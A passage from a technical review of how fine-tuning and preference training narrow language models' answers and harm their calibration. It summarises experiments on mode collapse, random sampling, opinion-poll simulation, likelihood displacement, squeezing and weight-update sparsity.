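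The researchers also sorted the problems by the kind of task a pupil has to do. Calculation accounted for about 49% of the human problems and 81% of those that models wrote when simply asked. Calculation and construction tasks, such as drawing a graph, together made up 96% of the models' problems, and the figure was still 96% after SFT or DPO on human problems. A similarity score would have counted the new numbers, names and phrasing as progress, even though pupils would have met hardly any more tasks in which they had to find a mistake in someone's reasoning or connect two representations.

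Quality also fell in some cases. Only 75% of the comments were acceptable after SFT, and only 76% of Llama's mathematics problems were solvable after DPO. In the feedback task, the DPO loss dropped almost to zero immediately because human and model comments differ so much in style that the model could satisfy the objective using style alone. UltraFeedback's pairs caused a related problem in the stance experiments.

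These results are compatible with the survey experiment. A survey answer is one choice from a short list, and even there it took about 3,000 examples to bring every model close to the human level. Tan and colleagues trained on roughly 700 mathematics problems and 1,500 comments, which can vary far more than survey answers. SFT that reached its optimum would reproduce the human share of calculation problems. Theirs didn't, which suggests too little data or training rather than a built-in limit of SFT. Even at that optimum, the model's problems would be only as varied as the human ones, nearly half of which were also calculations.

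### The order of the stages

The measured loss of variety at a stage depends on how much variety the earlier stages left. In Olmo 3, DPO removed 23 percentage points from the Instruct line and 4 from the Think line, but the Think line had only 38% of its variety left when DPO began. The smaller drop therefore does not show that DPO has a weaker effect on reasoning models.

A further explanation from Karouzos and colleagues is that DPO has little to change once a model's answers have narrowed, because the chosen and rejected answers are both close to what the model already writes. This is doubtful for Olmo 3, because its DPO pairs came largely from other models. The small amount of remaining variety may be a sufficient explanation.

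They also observe that the two lines end up about equally narrow, at 38% and 34%, and infer that the data determine when variety disappears but not how much is left at the end. But Instruct was trained from the Think model after SFT, and its DPO stage draws on the same pool of prompts as Think's, so two unrelated training runs might not end up so close together.

The summarisation experiment varied the order of two rounds of SFT. Training on news first and Reddit second gave a 56% win rate on news, and the reverse order gave 35%. But Karouzos and colleagues report only win rates for these runs, so the effect of order on variety is unknown. To measure it, researchers would need to fine-tune one base model several times, each time on different SFT data, then apply the same preference training to each resulting model and measure variety after every stage.

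## Comparisons of released base models with their tuned versions

In 2022 the pseudonymous writer Janus published *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post that did much to spread the idea that RLHF narrows a model's answers. Janus compared davinci, an OpenAI base model, with text-davinci-002, a later OpenAI model that followed instructions. When asked "Are bugs real?" repeatedly at a temperature of 1, text-davinci-002 replied each time, in almost the same words, that the question has no one answer. It often gave its next token a probability above 99%. Davinci's replies varied far more. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly preferred 97.

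Raising the temperature didn't restore the variety. At 1.4 little changed, and at 1.9 the output soon became incoherent. When Janus rewrote part of an answer about bugs and let the model continue from there, it usually returned to the same conclusion, once in exactly the same words.

In the post's original title, Janus attributed text-davinci-002's behaviour to RLHF. Several people then told Janus that OpenAI hadn't trained the model that way. OpenAI had fine-tuned it on answers that people rated highly, which is SFT on filtered data. Janus had discussed the model's behaviour with dozens of people over several months, and nobody had questioned the attribution. Janus also compared the model with the wrong base model, davinci, when OpenAI had built it from code-davinci-002.

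In 2023 other researchers at Conjecture, where Janus had done this work, tested text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF, and found that it didn't favour 97. On four prompts that call for a random number, the base model's probabilities were not consistently more evenly spread than those of the two tuned models. The researchers suggested that RLHF might even preserve variety better than plain fine-tuning, because of its KL penalty.

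Those measurements cover a single number in a handful of prompts. One critic pointed out that a model can have many choices at every token and still end every story with a wedding. The same critic reported that text-davinci-003's poems were much more alike than text-davinci-002's. Evidence from longer texts fits this objection. *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (2024) examined 4,374 stories from three OpenAI models and found that successive versions of GPT-3 became less able to write from different perspectives.

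Janus was right about how text-davinci-002 behaved and wrong about the reason, which a released pair of models can't show by itself.

### Sampling from a known distribution

Random choices are a useful test because the correct distribution is known. Jang and colleagues sent GPT-4o each prompt 200 times at a temperature of 1. The model answered 42 in 78% of calls when asked for an integer from 1 to 100, 7 in 97% when asked for one from 1 to 10, and heads in 85% when asked to flip a coin. When the prompt ruled out 42, the model answered 37 in 52% of calls, so the narrowing is not specific to 42.

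The most common answer differed between chatbots. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 47 every time and Llama 3.3 70B answered 53 in 89% of calls, but GPT-5.4 gave its most common answer, 73, in only 11%. A finished chatbot can give much more varied answers than GPT-4o on this task, although GPT-5.4's weren't uniformly distributed either.

To compare base models with tuned ones, the researchers turned to smaller models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each prompt stated a distribution, such as 70% A and 30% B, and asked for one draw from it. There were five such targets, including a fair coin and a uniform choice from 1 to 5. The table gives the average TV distance between the target and 200 answers:

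| Model | Version | Mean TV distance from target |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 | Base | 0.236 |
| | After SFT | 0.321 |
| | After DPO | 0.411 |
| | After RL with verifiable rewards | 0.442 |
| Qwen2.5 | Base | 0.203 |
| | Base with further pretraining (Coder) | 0.168 |
| | Instruct | 0.540 |
| Mistral v0.3 | Base | 0.20 |
| | Instruct | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 | Base | 0.19 |
| | Instruct | 0.34 |

The base models weren't reliable samplers either. Those from Llama, Mistral and Qwen all missed both of the uneven five-option targets by a total variation distance of at least 0.30. Tuning helped in one case, reducing the distance between Llama's answers and the 70/30 target from 0.15 to 0.02. On average, though, every tuned model did worse than its base.

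In OLMo-2, SFT and DPO each added about 0.09 to the distance, and the last stage added 0.03. DPO raised the distance from 0.321 to 0.411, although the size of this increase may depend on the preference data and the preceding SFT.

Two of the other comparisons help narrow down the cause. Qwen2.5-Coder, which is the Qwen base model after trillions more tokens of pretraining, sampled slightly better than the original, so more training doesn't by itself damage sampling. Mistral's public description of its tuned model mentions SFT but no RLHF, and the model's gap is larger than that of Llama, whose developers did use RLHF. As with text-davinci-002, preference-based training isn't necessary for the effect. SFT could also produce it if the dataset includes requests for a random choice, each paired with a single target answer.

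However, the base and tuned models received different prompts. Base models don't reliably follow bare instructions, so the researchers showed them three worked examples first, while the tuned models got only the request in their usual chat format. The examples may have encouraged more varied answers from the base models. A further experiment removed the difference in prompts.

### Scaling the weight change up and down

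Jang and colleagues subtracted a base model's parameters, or weights, from those of its tuned version, which gives the total change, and then added a chosen fraction of it back to the base model:

$$\theta(\alpha) = \theta_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{tuned}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

At $\alpha = 0$ this is the base model, and at $\alpha = 1$ it is the tuned model. At 0.5 every weight lies halfway between the two, and at 1.25 every weight has moved a quarter further than training took it. All the versions received the same prompt with three examples, so only the weights differed. The mean TV distances from the five targets were:

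| α | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, base to SFT | 0.236 | 0.234 | 0.254 | 0.274 | 0.317 | 0.410 |
| Qwen2.5, base to Instruct | 0.198 | 0.248 | 0.291 | 0.379 | 0.459 | 0.519 |

Sampling got worse as more of the change was applied, except for a negligible improvement at the start of the OLMo-2 series. Over the full range, the average probability of the model's most likely answer also rose, from 0.40 to 0.55 in OLMo-2 and from 0.59 to 0.95 in Qwen2.5. The difference in prompts therefore can't explain the whole gap. It explained some of the gap for Qwen2.5, whose tuned version scored 0.459 with the examples and 0.540 in its chat format. For OLMo-2's SFT model, the format made almost no difference.

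The experiment links the narrowing to the weights that tuning changed, but it scales all the changes from tuning together, including those that made the model follow instructions. It doesn't isolate preference-based training, since the OLMo-2 series covers only SFT and the Qwen series combines all the stages. Nobody trained the versions at 1.25, and they could be worse for other reasons, though the steady rise in the favourite's probability suggests narrowing more than a general breakdown.

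### Lost answers and answers that don't come up

A model that nearly always answers "heads" may still contain the information that a coin has two sides. Jang and colleagues tested this by asking GPT-4o either to list 20 draws in one reply or to state the probabilities. In both cases the average total variation (TV) distance from the target distribution was 0.03, compared with 0.52 when it gave one answer per call. They tried seven ways of improving the single answers, such as describing the bias to the model or guiding it through a sampling procedure, but none brought the average below 0.43.

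This contrast is less impressive than it looks because the prompts stated the target percentages, and a model that writes "70% A, 30% B" after reading those figures has only repeated them. Ten lists for the same task also had almost the same order, and those for the coin tended to alternate between heads and tails, so the lists weren't random draws. The collapse returned when the researchers asked for a list with a single item.

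Opinion polls are a better test, because the prompt doesn't contain the result. The researchers took 100 questions from Pew Research Center surveys and had GPT-4o answer each one as 100 different people, described by traits such as age, race and party. For 57 of the 100 person-question pairs they checked more closely, GPT-4o gave the same answer in all 50 attempts. The pooled answers had an average total variation distance of 0.46 from the real results. When the researchers asked GPT-4o in a single call to estimate how the public had answered, the distance was 0.22. The model therefore contained information about disagreement that its individual answers didn't reflect.

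Zhang and colleagues, who proposed typicality bias as a cause of mode collapse, tested a similar remedy. Their prompt asks for several answers, each with a probability, instead of one. They had successive versions of Tulu 3, a 70-billion-parameter model built on Llama 3.1, write poems, and measured the poems' semantic diversity on a scale from 0% to 100%. The base model scored 45.4%. With an ordinary prompt, the score was 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO. The DPO model's score was 23.8% of the base model's with the ordinary prompt and 66.8% with the new one.

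People noticed the difference too. Raters scored how unlike each other two outputs were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | One answer at a time | A plain list of answers | Answers with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all of the improvement came from asking for several at once. A model writing its third joke has the first two in its context and can avoid repeating them, which it can't do when each joke comes from a separate call. For poems and stories, asking for probabilities helped more.

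The 66.8% figure measures how varied the poems were, not whether the base model would have written them. Zhang and colleagues could even raise the variety by asking for answers with lower probabilities. Their test with American states comes closer to checking whether the proportions match the base model's. Direct requests to name a state kept producing the same few, such as California and Texas. When Claude 4 Sonnet gave probabilities for the states instead, these were close to how often each name appears in a public collection of pretraining text (a KL divergence of 0.12). That collection is only a stand-in for Anthropic's training data, which isn't public.

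These results seem to contradict Karouzos and colleagues, who concluded from Olmo 3 that changes made after training can't restore variety. But they tested stopping the model from writing out its reasoning. Their prompt still asked for one answer, and the model gave its usual one. Zhang and colleagues changed what the prompt asked for, and their result shows that the tuned model could still produce many of the other poems. The default hadn't widened, since a user who asks the tuned model for one poem still gets the narrow range. Dierking and colleagues similarly found that they could restore steerability with a little training on recognising the opposing answer.

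Rewording a question can also bring out other answers. In the survey experiment, Jang and colleagues randomly varied the order of the options, the phrasing of the question and the position of the personal description. This reduced the distance between the simulated and real results from 0.46 to 0.36. Raising the temperature to 1.5 achieved only about 15% of that improvement in a smaller test, and changing punctuation or spacing did almost nothing. The differences between simulated Democrats and Republicans also came closer to the real ones, which suggests that the added variety wasn't just noise.

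*Mapping from Meaning* (2025) likewise found that Llama 2's chat version was more sensitive to rewording than its base model. Janus had similarly noticed that an entirely different prompt often changed text-davinci-002's most common number, and that a prompt imitating a Python programming session produced a fairly even spread of numbers. Repeating one prompt may therefore make a chatbot's answers look more uniform than they are across many users, who phrase their questions differently.

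In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) asked nine models how likely a traveller was to choose each of 300 American airports. Each model's top choices soon settled when the researchers repeated the question, but the distributions differed greatly between models, even among the Llama models. The choice of model affected the results more than the wording of the prompt did. At most one of these distributions can be right about real travellers, so a model's consistent answer about a population doesn't show that it has learned the population's true preferences.

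### Matching the spread of public opinion

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, made the best-known early comparison of language models with opinion polls. They tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs on survey questions and compared the models' distributions over the answers with those of the American public. The base models matched the public more closely than the models tuned with human feedback did. The tuned group included models trained by supervised learning as well as by reinforcement learning, so, like Janus's comparison, this one can't show whether RLHF caused the difference.

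Later studies disagreed about whether tuned models can stand in for survey respondents. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, argue that much of the disagreement comes from mixing up two tasks. One is to answer as individual respondents whose answers add up to a distribution, and the other is to predict the distribution directly. They tested three base models and their tuned versions on both tasks, using 59 Pew questions about the economy with four options each. For the first task, the models answered in free text, as in an interview, and another model assigned each answer to an option. The table gives the average TV distance from the real results:

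| Model | Base, answering | Tuned, answering | Base, predicting | Tuned, predicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

The tuned models were much worse than the base models at answering, even though the researchers had raised the tuned models' temperature to 1.5 to encourage variety. The tuned models were usually a little better at predicting. Claude Opus 4.6, which has no available base model, predicted best, at 0.142.

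The base models matched public opinion better than the tuned models, but only about as well as a guess that gives all four options equal shares, which has a TV distance of 0.271. The tuned models' individual answers did much worse than this guess by the same measure. The base models did better on a second measure, which counts "strongly agree" in place of "agree" as a smaller error than "strongly agree" in place of "disagree". They beat the equal guess on this second measure in 20 of 21 comparisons, so their errors tended to fall on neighbouring options.

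Most of the prompts named a group, such as Republicans or people with high incomes, so the averages cover more than default answers. The differences between groups were about 70% of their real size in the base models and about twice their real size in the tuned ones. This exaggeration fits the idea that a tuned model speaking for a group gives that group's most typical answer nearly every time. If 60% of one group and 40% of another support a policy, a model that always gives each group's majority answer turns a gap of 20 points into one of 100.

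The effect of tuning also depends on how much people agree on an answer. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) combined 20 datasets of human answers, from opinion polls to moral dilemmas and risky choices, and compared 13 base models with their tuned versions. A model scores 100 if it matches the human distribution perfectly and 0 if it does no better than a guess that gives all options equal shares. On questions where most people gave the same answer, tuning improved the score by up to 40 points. The gain shrank as people disagreed more, and the base models did better on the most divided questions.

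However, the two kinds of model did different tasks. Hu and colleagues read the base models' distributions from the probabilities of the answer letters, but asked the tuned models to state percentages, because that gave better results. The tuned models were therefore predicting people's answers, a task at which they tend to be stronger, yet they still did worse than the base models on the most divided questions. This may be partly because a base model that can't predict people's answers and spreads its probability over all the options will be nearly right when people split almost evenly.

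In a statistical analysis in the same work, narrower distributions lowered the tuned models' scores by an average of 1.74 points, while everything else about tuning raised them by 6.46. Hu and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to better instruction following. They also tested Centaur, a version of Llama fine-tuned on people's choices in psychology experiments. It matched people better than its base model did and kept the base model's ability to represent disagreement. As in the experiments with human-written targets, fine-tuning need not narrow a model's answers if the data contain the spread of human answers.

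### Confidence before and after tuning

For questions with a correct answer, researchers can check whether a model's probabilities are any good as a measure of confidence. A model is well calibrated if it is right about 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%, and likewise at other levels. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts $N$ predictions into bins $B_m$ by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin:

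$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Calibration error is 0 for a perfectly calibrated model and 0.30 for a model that is always 90% confident but right 60% of the time.

OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 made the effect of tuning on calibration widely known. The base model's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy, but the model was much less well calibrated after RLHF. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) still cites that report as evidence that tuning can harm calibration even as accuracy improves.

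Rewarding correct answers can have this effect even in a simple case. Suppose the best a model can do on some type of question is to assign 60% probability to answer A and 40% to B. It will be right 52% of the time if it answers in those proportions (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), and 60% of the time if it always answers A. The reward therefore favours always answering A, and the model's probability for A rises towards 100% although A is still wrong in 40% of cases. A test that counts only the model's most likely answer would show no change in accuracy.

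Newer models show a similar pattern. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) compares seven Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 models before and after instruction tuning on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test. Accuracy changed by at most three percentage points, but calibration error rose from at most 0.07 in the base models to between 0.33 and 0.66 in the tuned ones. The largest Gemma model's calibration error rose from 0.04 to 0.48, and its tuned version answered 47.8% of questions correctly. If the tuned version was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 96%, so it gave the correct answer very little probability on roughly half of the questions.

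Tuned models normally receive questions in a chat format, which might itself make them overconfident. To separate this effect from that of tuning, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, gave six base models and their tuned versions the same plain prompt, then tested the tuned versions again in chat format. On MMLU, an easier version of MMLU-Pro, tuning raised the calibration error by 0.131 on average, and the chat format added another 0.027. The increase from tuning ranged from 0.02 for Llama 3.1 70B to 0.32 for the smallest Gemma model.

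The researchers also showed the tuned models a question and an answer, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. Average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own earlier reply than when the same answer appeared in the user's message. Some of the overconfidence therefore depends on who seems to have given the answer, and software can reduce it by presenting the model's answer as the user's.

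These comparisons again measure the combined effect of all tuning stages. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to expect the stages to affect calibration differently. If a model is 70% confident on some set of questions but right only 60% of the time, it could lower its cross-entropy loss by shifting some probability away from its most likely answer. Pretraining should make this easy improvement, provided the model can tell from the question alone how its own answers are likely to be distributed. The argument also applies to SFT, which uses the same loss, but not to RLHF, DPO or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, whose objectives don't penalise overconfidence in the same way.

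One study tested calibration on open questions, where the same answer can take many forms. It sampled 50 answers to each question at a temperature of 1, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. In more than 650 tests across four model families, base models were nearly always well calibrated when they answered directly, while many tuned models were overconfident. The study also compared three versions of Mistral 7B from a single line of training. The base model and the SFT version were better calibrated than the version that had also gone through DPO, which was clearly miscalibrated. In this line, at least, most of the loss of calibration came from the preference stage.

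A model's confidence can differ from its accuracy even when its answers haven't narrowed. When the base models reasoned step by step about mathematics, they became underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right but made up a much smaller share of the 50 answers. SFT can also worsen calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite earlier work that identified instruction tuning and synthetic training data as the main causes of poor calibration, and OLMo-2's ability to sample from a stated distribution had already declined after SFT. The theory predicts only that SFT will match confidence to the answers in its own dataset, so a model trained on an overconfident teacher's answers can become overconfident too.

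## What changes inside the model

Tuning changes a base model through many thousands of small updates to its weights. In each update, the training software calculates the loss on a few examples and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning each adjust the probabilities of different answers, which helps to explain why some answers become dominant and others disappear.

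### One step of supervised fine-tuning

Before a model outputs probabilities, it gives every token a raw score, or logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and rescaling the results so that they sum to one. If the target is token $t$, an SFT step of size $\eta$ pushes the logit of each token $i$ by

$$\Delta z_i = \eta\,\big(\mathbb{1}[i = t] - \pi_i\big)$$

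where the first term in the brackets is 1 for the target and 0 for every other token. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the second is the target. The pushes are then −0.5, +0.7 and −0.2 times $\eta$. A target that already has a probability of 99% gets almost no push, so SFT mostly changes tokens that the model did not expect.

A model uses the same weights for every prompt, so a training step on one example also changes its answers to others. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, fine-tuned small Pythia and Qwen models on 5,000 examples and tracked the probability of answers other than the targets. Paraphrases of a target became slightly more likely at first and less likely later, while scrambled versions of it became less likely throughout. Answers to other training prompts kept becoming more likely even when they didn't fit the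 question, which may be one way SFT causes hallucinations.

SFT therefore strengthens whatever the target answers have in common, including their style. In the same experiments, training on one answer written by ChatGPT made other ChatGPT answers more likely, even when their content was very different.

### How DPO can lower the preferred answer

The DPO loss depends only on how the odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one have changed from the reference model. The loss falls if the chosen answer becomes more likely, but also if both answers become less likely and the rejected one drops faster. The probability they lose then goes to answers outside the pair. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*.

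A small invented model shows how it can happen. The model answers a question with "No", "Never" or "Yes", and training can change only one internal number, $h$, which controls how far the model leans towards agreement. Raising $h$ by 1 adds 1 to the logit of "Yes", subtracts 1 from that of "No" and subtracts 2 from that of "Never". The training pair prefers "No" to "Never", and β is 0.1:

| Change in $h$ | No (chosen) | Never (rejected) | Yes | Odds of No to Never | DPO loss |
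|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 2 to 1 | 0.693 |
| +1 | 41% | 8% | 51% | 5.4 to 1 | 0.644 |
| +3 | 1.5% | 0.04% | 98.5% | 40 to 1 | 0.554 |

Raising $h$ is the only way to widen the gap between "No" and "Never", but it also makes "Yes" the default, even though the loss improves at every step. This happens because the words share internal features. If the model could adjust each word's logit separately, a DPO step would raise the logit for "No", lower the one for "Never" and leave the one for "Yes" unchanged, so "No" would gain probability.

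A real model has thousands of such features, so this outcome is less certain to occur, but Razin and colleagues did observe it. They gave models statements to agree or disagree with in one word, ran a round of SFT on the preferred word, and then applied DPO to a single prompt. In OLMo-1B, training to prefer "No" over "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that rose most in probability. In Llama-3-8B, training to prefer "Sure" over "Yes" lowered the probability of "Sure" from 0.98 to 0.39, while "Maybe", "No" and "Never" became more likely.

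Their analysis explains which words become more likely. To choose the next word, a language model computes an internal vector and compares it with a stored vector for each word in its vocabulary. Training on a preferred word and a rejected word moves the internal vector in the direction of the preferred word's stored vector minus the rejected word's. If the two words have similar meanings, the subtraction removes most of what they share, and a word with the opposite meaning may match the remaining direction better than either of them.

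Training a model to refuse unsafe requests can make it refuse fewer of them. Razin and colleagues took two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests, had each write two answers to every request, and used DPO to train them to prefer refusals. The refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so the training favoured one refusal over another.

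To find the pairs that cause displacement, the researchers scored each pair by how similar its two answers are in the model's internal representations. On UltraFeedback, training on pairs with high scores made the chosen answers less likely, while training on pairs with low scores made them more likely. Training on only the 5% of refusal pairs with the lowest scores raised the refusal rate. Displacement is often harmless in general chat training, because the probability may shift to another good answer in slightly different words.

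In the stance experiments, the two answers in most UltraFeedback pairs share a stance. Training on such similar answers could shift probability to an answer that was not part of any comparison. It is unknown whether this contributed to the modest drift away from neutral answers.

### Squeezing probability into the favourite

As a second side effect, the push against rejected answers can move probability from other tokens to the most likely one. On its own, this push lowers the rejected token's logit and raises every other token's logit in proportion to that token's current probability. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 70%, 20%, 9% and 1%, and the last is the rejected one. After one step of size 1, they have 80.3%, 13.9%, 5.6% and 0.2%. The most likely token gains about ten percentage points, of which less than one comes from the rejected token and the rest from the two tokens that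 weren't rejected.

Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. It is strongest when the rejected answer was already unlikely and one token was already much more likely than the others. Where the chosen and rejected answers share all the preceding text, raising the probability of the chosen token cancels the effect. After the answers diverge, training lowers the probability of each rejected token without that offset.

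To measure squeezing, the researchers looked up the model's most likely token at each position of the preferred answers. Over eight passes of DPO, the summed log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63. Nearly all the other answers they tracked became less likely, including the preferred answers and their paraphrases. The most likely tokens don't necessarily form a good answer, so long DPO runs can strengthen a bias the model already had, such as repeating phrases.

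DPO can therefore narrow a model's answers through squeezing, regardless of what raters liked. Squeezing shifts probability towards the answer that was already most likely, whereas the closed-form optimum predicts narrowing around answers with high rewards.

The source of the rejected answers should matter. Training is on-policy if the current version of the model writes the answers, and off-policy if they come from a fixed dataset or another model. On-policy rejected answers tend to be fairly likely under the model, which should weaken the squeeze. Ren and Sutherland imitated this effect by running SFT on both the chosen and the rejected answers before DPO. Before DPO, the resulting model was slightly worse than one trained the usual way, winning 47% of comparisons against it. After four passes of DPO it was better, winning 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude.

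On-policy answers don't prevent displacement, though. Razin and colleagues' refusal pairs came from the models themselves, and refusals still fell sharply because the paired answers were too similar. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats squeezing and displacement as one effect and traces it to the push against rejected answers. But *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) suggests that this push may also help DPO generalise better than SFT.

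### Reinforcing what the model already writes

On-policy reinforcement learning directly raises or lowers the probability of only the answers that the model generates during training, so it can't directly reinforce an answer that the model never generates, however good.

In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) pretrained their own models, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters, which let them trace what reward-based training amplifies. The pretraining text included up to three sets of mathematics solutions in recognisable formats. TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 used different styles of program code, and OpenMathInstruct2 used ordinary prose. They then trained the models on school mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

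A small model pretrained on all three sets was writing almost every solution in the TinyGSM format within its first pass over the problems. The format a model settled on was usually the one with the highest accuracy after pretraining. One model began with 62% of its solutions in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in the TinyGSM format, but ended up using TinyGSM. When the researchers doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the starting shares were similar, but the model settled on OpenMathInstruct1 and became less accurate. The larger models tended to settle on prose.

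Reinforcement learning can therefore turn a minority habit into the default, and the result can depend on pretraining in ways that can't be predicted from how common each habit was at the start. A KL penalty ten times as strong preserved some solutions in a second format at about the same accuracy. The rewards were based on correctness, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about preferences. Raters who slightly prefer one format would give a similar but noisier signal.

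The essay *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* shows how a modest reward gap can produce an extreme default. In its toy example, a model completes "We had a" with "wedding" for a reward of 1 or "party" for a reward of 0.5. The probability of "wedding" rises from 50% to 88% in four attempts and keeps rising towards 100%, because each "party" lowers the model's estimate of the average reward and makes the next "wedding" look better than expected. Commenters replied that the cause was the example's fixed learning rate and lack of exploration. But the optimum without a KL penalty is just as extreme, so a more accurate estimate of the average would change only how the model gets there. One of the essay's two contributors later wrote that new evidence had made him think RLHF was less responsible for mode collapse than he had believed.

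### Changes at the start of an answer

Researchers can also see where in an answer the change occurs by giving two versions of a model the same text and comparing their next-token probabilities. Lin and colleagues compared base and tuned models this way in 2023. In 2024, another group described a related pattern, in which the changes from safety training were concentrated in the first few tokens.

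Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Preference Signals*, used the method to compare a Llama 3 model trained with several rounds of DPO with the SFT model it came from. They had the DPO model answer 1,000 instructions and measured the KL divergence between the two models at each token position. The divergence was highest in the early tokens and then fell considerably. Given the DPO model's opening, the SFT model would have continued in much the same way.

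Changing the first word of an answer can change the rest of it, because the model conditions each token on the text so far. Suppose a model asked about a car ban starts with "Yes" 40% of the time and "There" 60% of the time. Answers that start with "Yes" support the ban in 95% of cases, and those that start with "There" (as in "There are arguments on both sides") do so in 10%, so 44% of all answers support the ban. If training lowers the share of "Yes" openings to 5%, support falls to about 14%, even if each opening still leads to support as often as before.

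Qi and colleagues also shortened the answers in the training data to see how much of each one preference training needs. The table gives the score of a reward model on RewardBench, a test of how well reward models pick the better answer, and the win rate of a DPO model on AlpacaEval, adjusted for length:

| Share of each answer kept | Reward model's score | DPO model's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 75.9% | 24.9% |
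| First 50% | 75.9% | 25.2% |
| First 40% | 76.4% | 24.9% |
| First 33% | 70.0% | 23.5% |
| First 25% | 69.9% | 21.1% |

Discarding the second half of every answer when training with DPO made almost no difference, but training on only the first quarter gave no improvement over the model's original win rate of 21.5%. In these experiments, the useful information therefore lies mostly in the first half of the answer and extends beyond the first few words.

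The curve of divergence by token position can also exaggerate how much of the change is at the start. Later tokens are often easy to predict from the preceding text, which leaves two models less room to differ, but small differences add up over a long answer. If the divergence averaged 0.3 over the first 20 tokens and 0.03 over the next 400, the later tokens would contribute twice as much to the total as the first 20. Janus's test of text-davinci-002 also suggests that tuning can affect more than openings, since the model usually returned to its typical conclusion after Janus rewrote part of an answer.

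### Changes in the weights

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared the weights of published models before and after each training stage. They counted a weight as unchanged if it had moved by no more than 0.00001. Between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights were unchanged after RL or a preference method such as DPO, compared with 6% to 15% after SFT.

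Preference training can change a model's behaviour substantially while leaving most of its weights unchanged. In the 70-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3, DPO left 95.2% of the weights as they were, but the semantic diversity of the model's poems fell by almost half at that stage in Zhang and colleagues' test. The other 4.8% amounts to more than three billion weights, spread across nearly all parts of the network. The changes to most weight matrices are close to full rank, meaning that they don't reduce to a few simple directions.

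The training method also turned out to matter less than the source of the training answers:

| Method | Training answers | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| DPO (Tulu 3 8B) | Close to what the model already writes | 81.4% |
| DPO (Zephyr 7B) | Unlike what the model writes | 7.7% |
| SFT (Qwen2.5-Math 7B) | The model's own answers, filtered | 91.2% |
| SFT (Llama 3.1 8B) | Unlike what the model writes | 6.8% |

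Removing the KL penalty and the limits on update size made almost no difference, with 68.8% of weights unchanged instead of 69.8%. However, these comparisons mix several models and training recipes, so the source of the answers may not fully explain the contrast.

Later work casts doubt on what "unchanged" means. Models usually store weights in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, calculate that a weight has to change by roughly 1/256 of its size before the stored value changes. For a weight of 0.02, that is about 0.00008. At a typical learning rate for reinforcement learning, one step moves a weight by about 0.000003, so it would take some 26 steps in the same direction to register. In their runs, about 99% of the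 weights received a non-zero gradient at each step, but rounding hid about 99% of the resulting changes. (Training software usually keeps a more precise copy in which small changes accumulate.)

The learning rate had the largest effect on sparsity, the share of weights left unchanged. SFT typically uses a higher learning rate than reinforcement learning, so part of the difference between the two methods may come from step size. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated the measurement with a test suited to bfloat16 and still found more unchanged weights after reinforcement learning (36% to 92%) than after SFT (0.6% to 18.8%). When they raised the learning rate, most of the sparsity in reinforcement learning disappeared.

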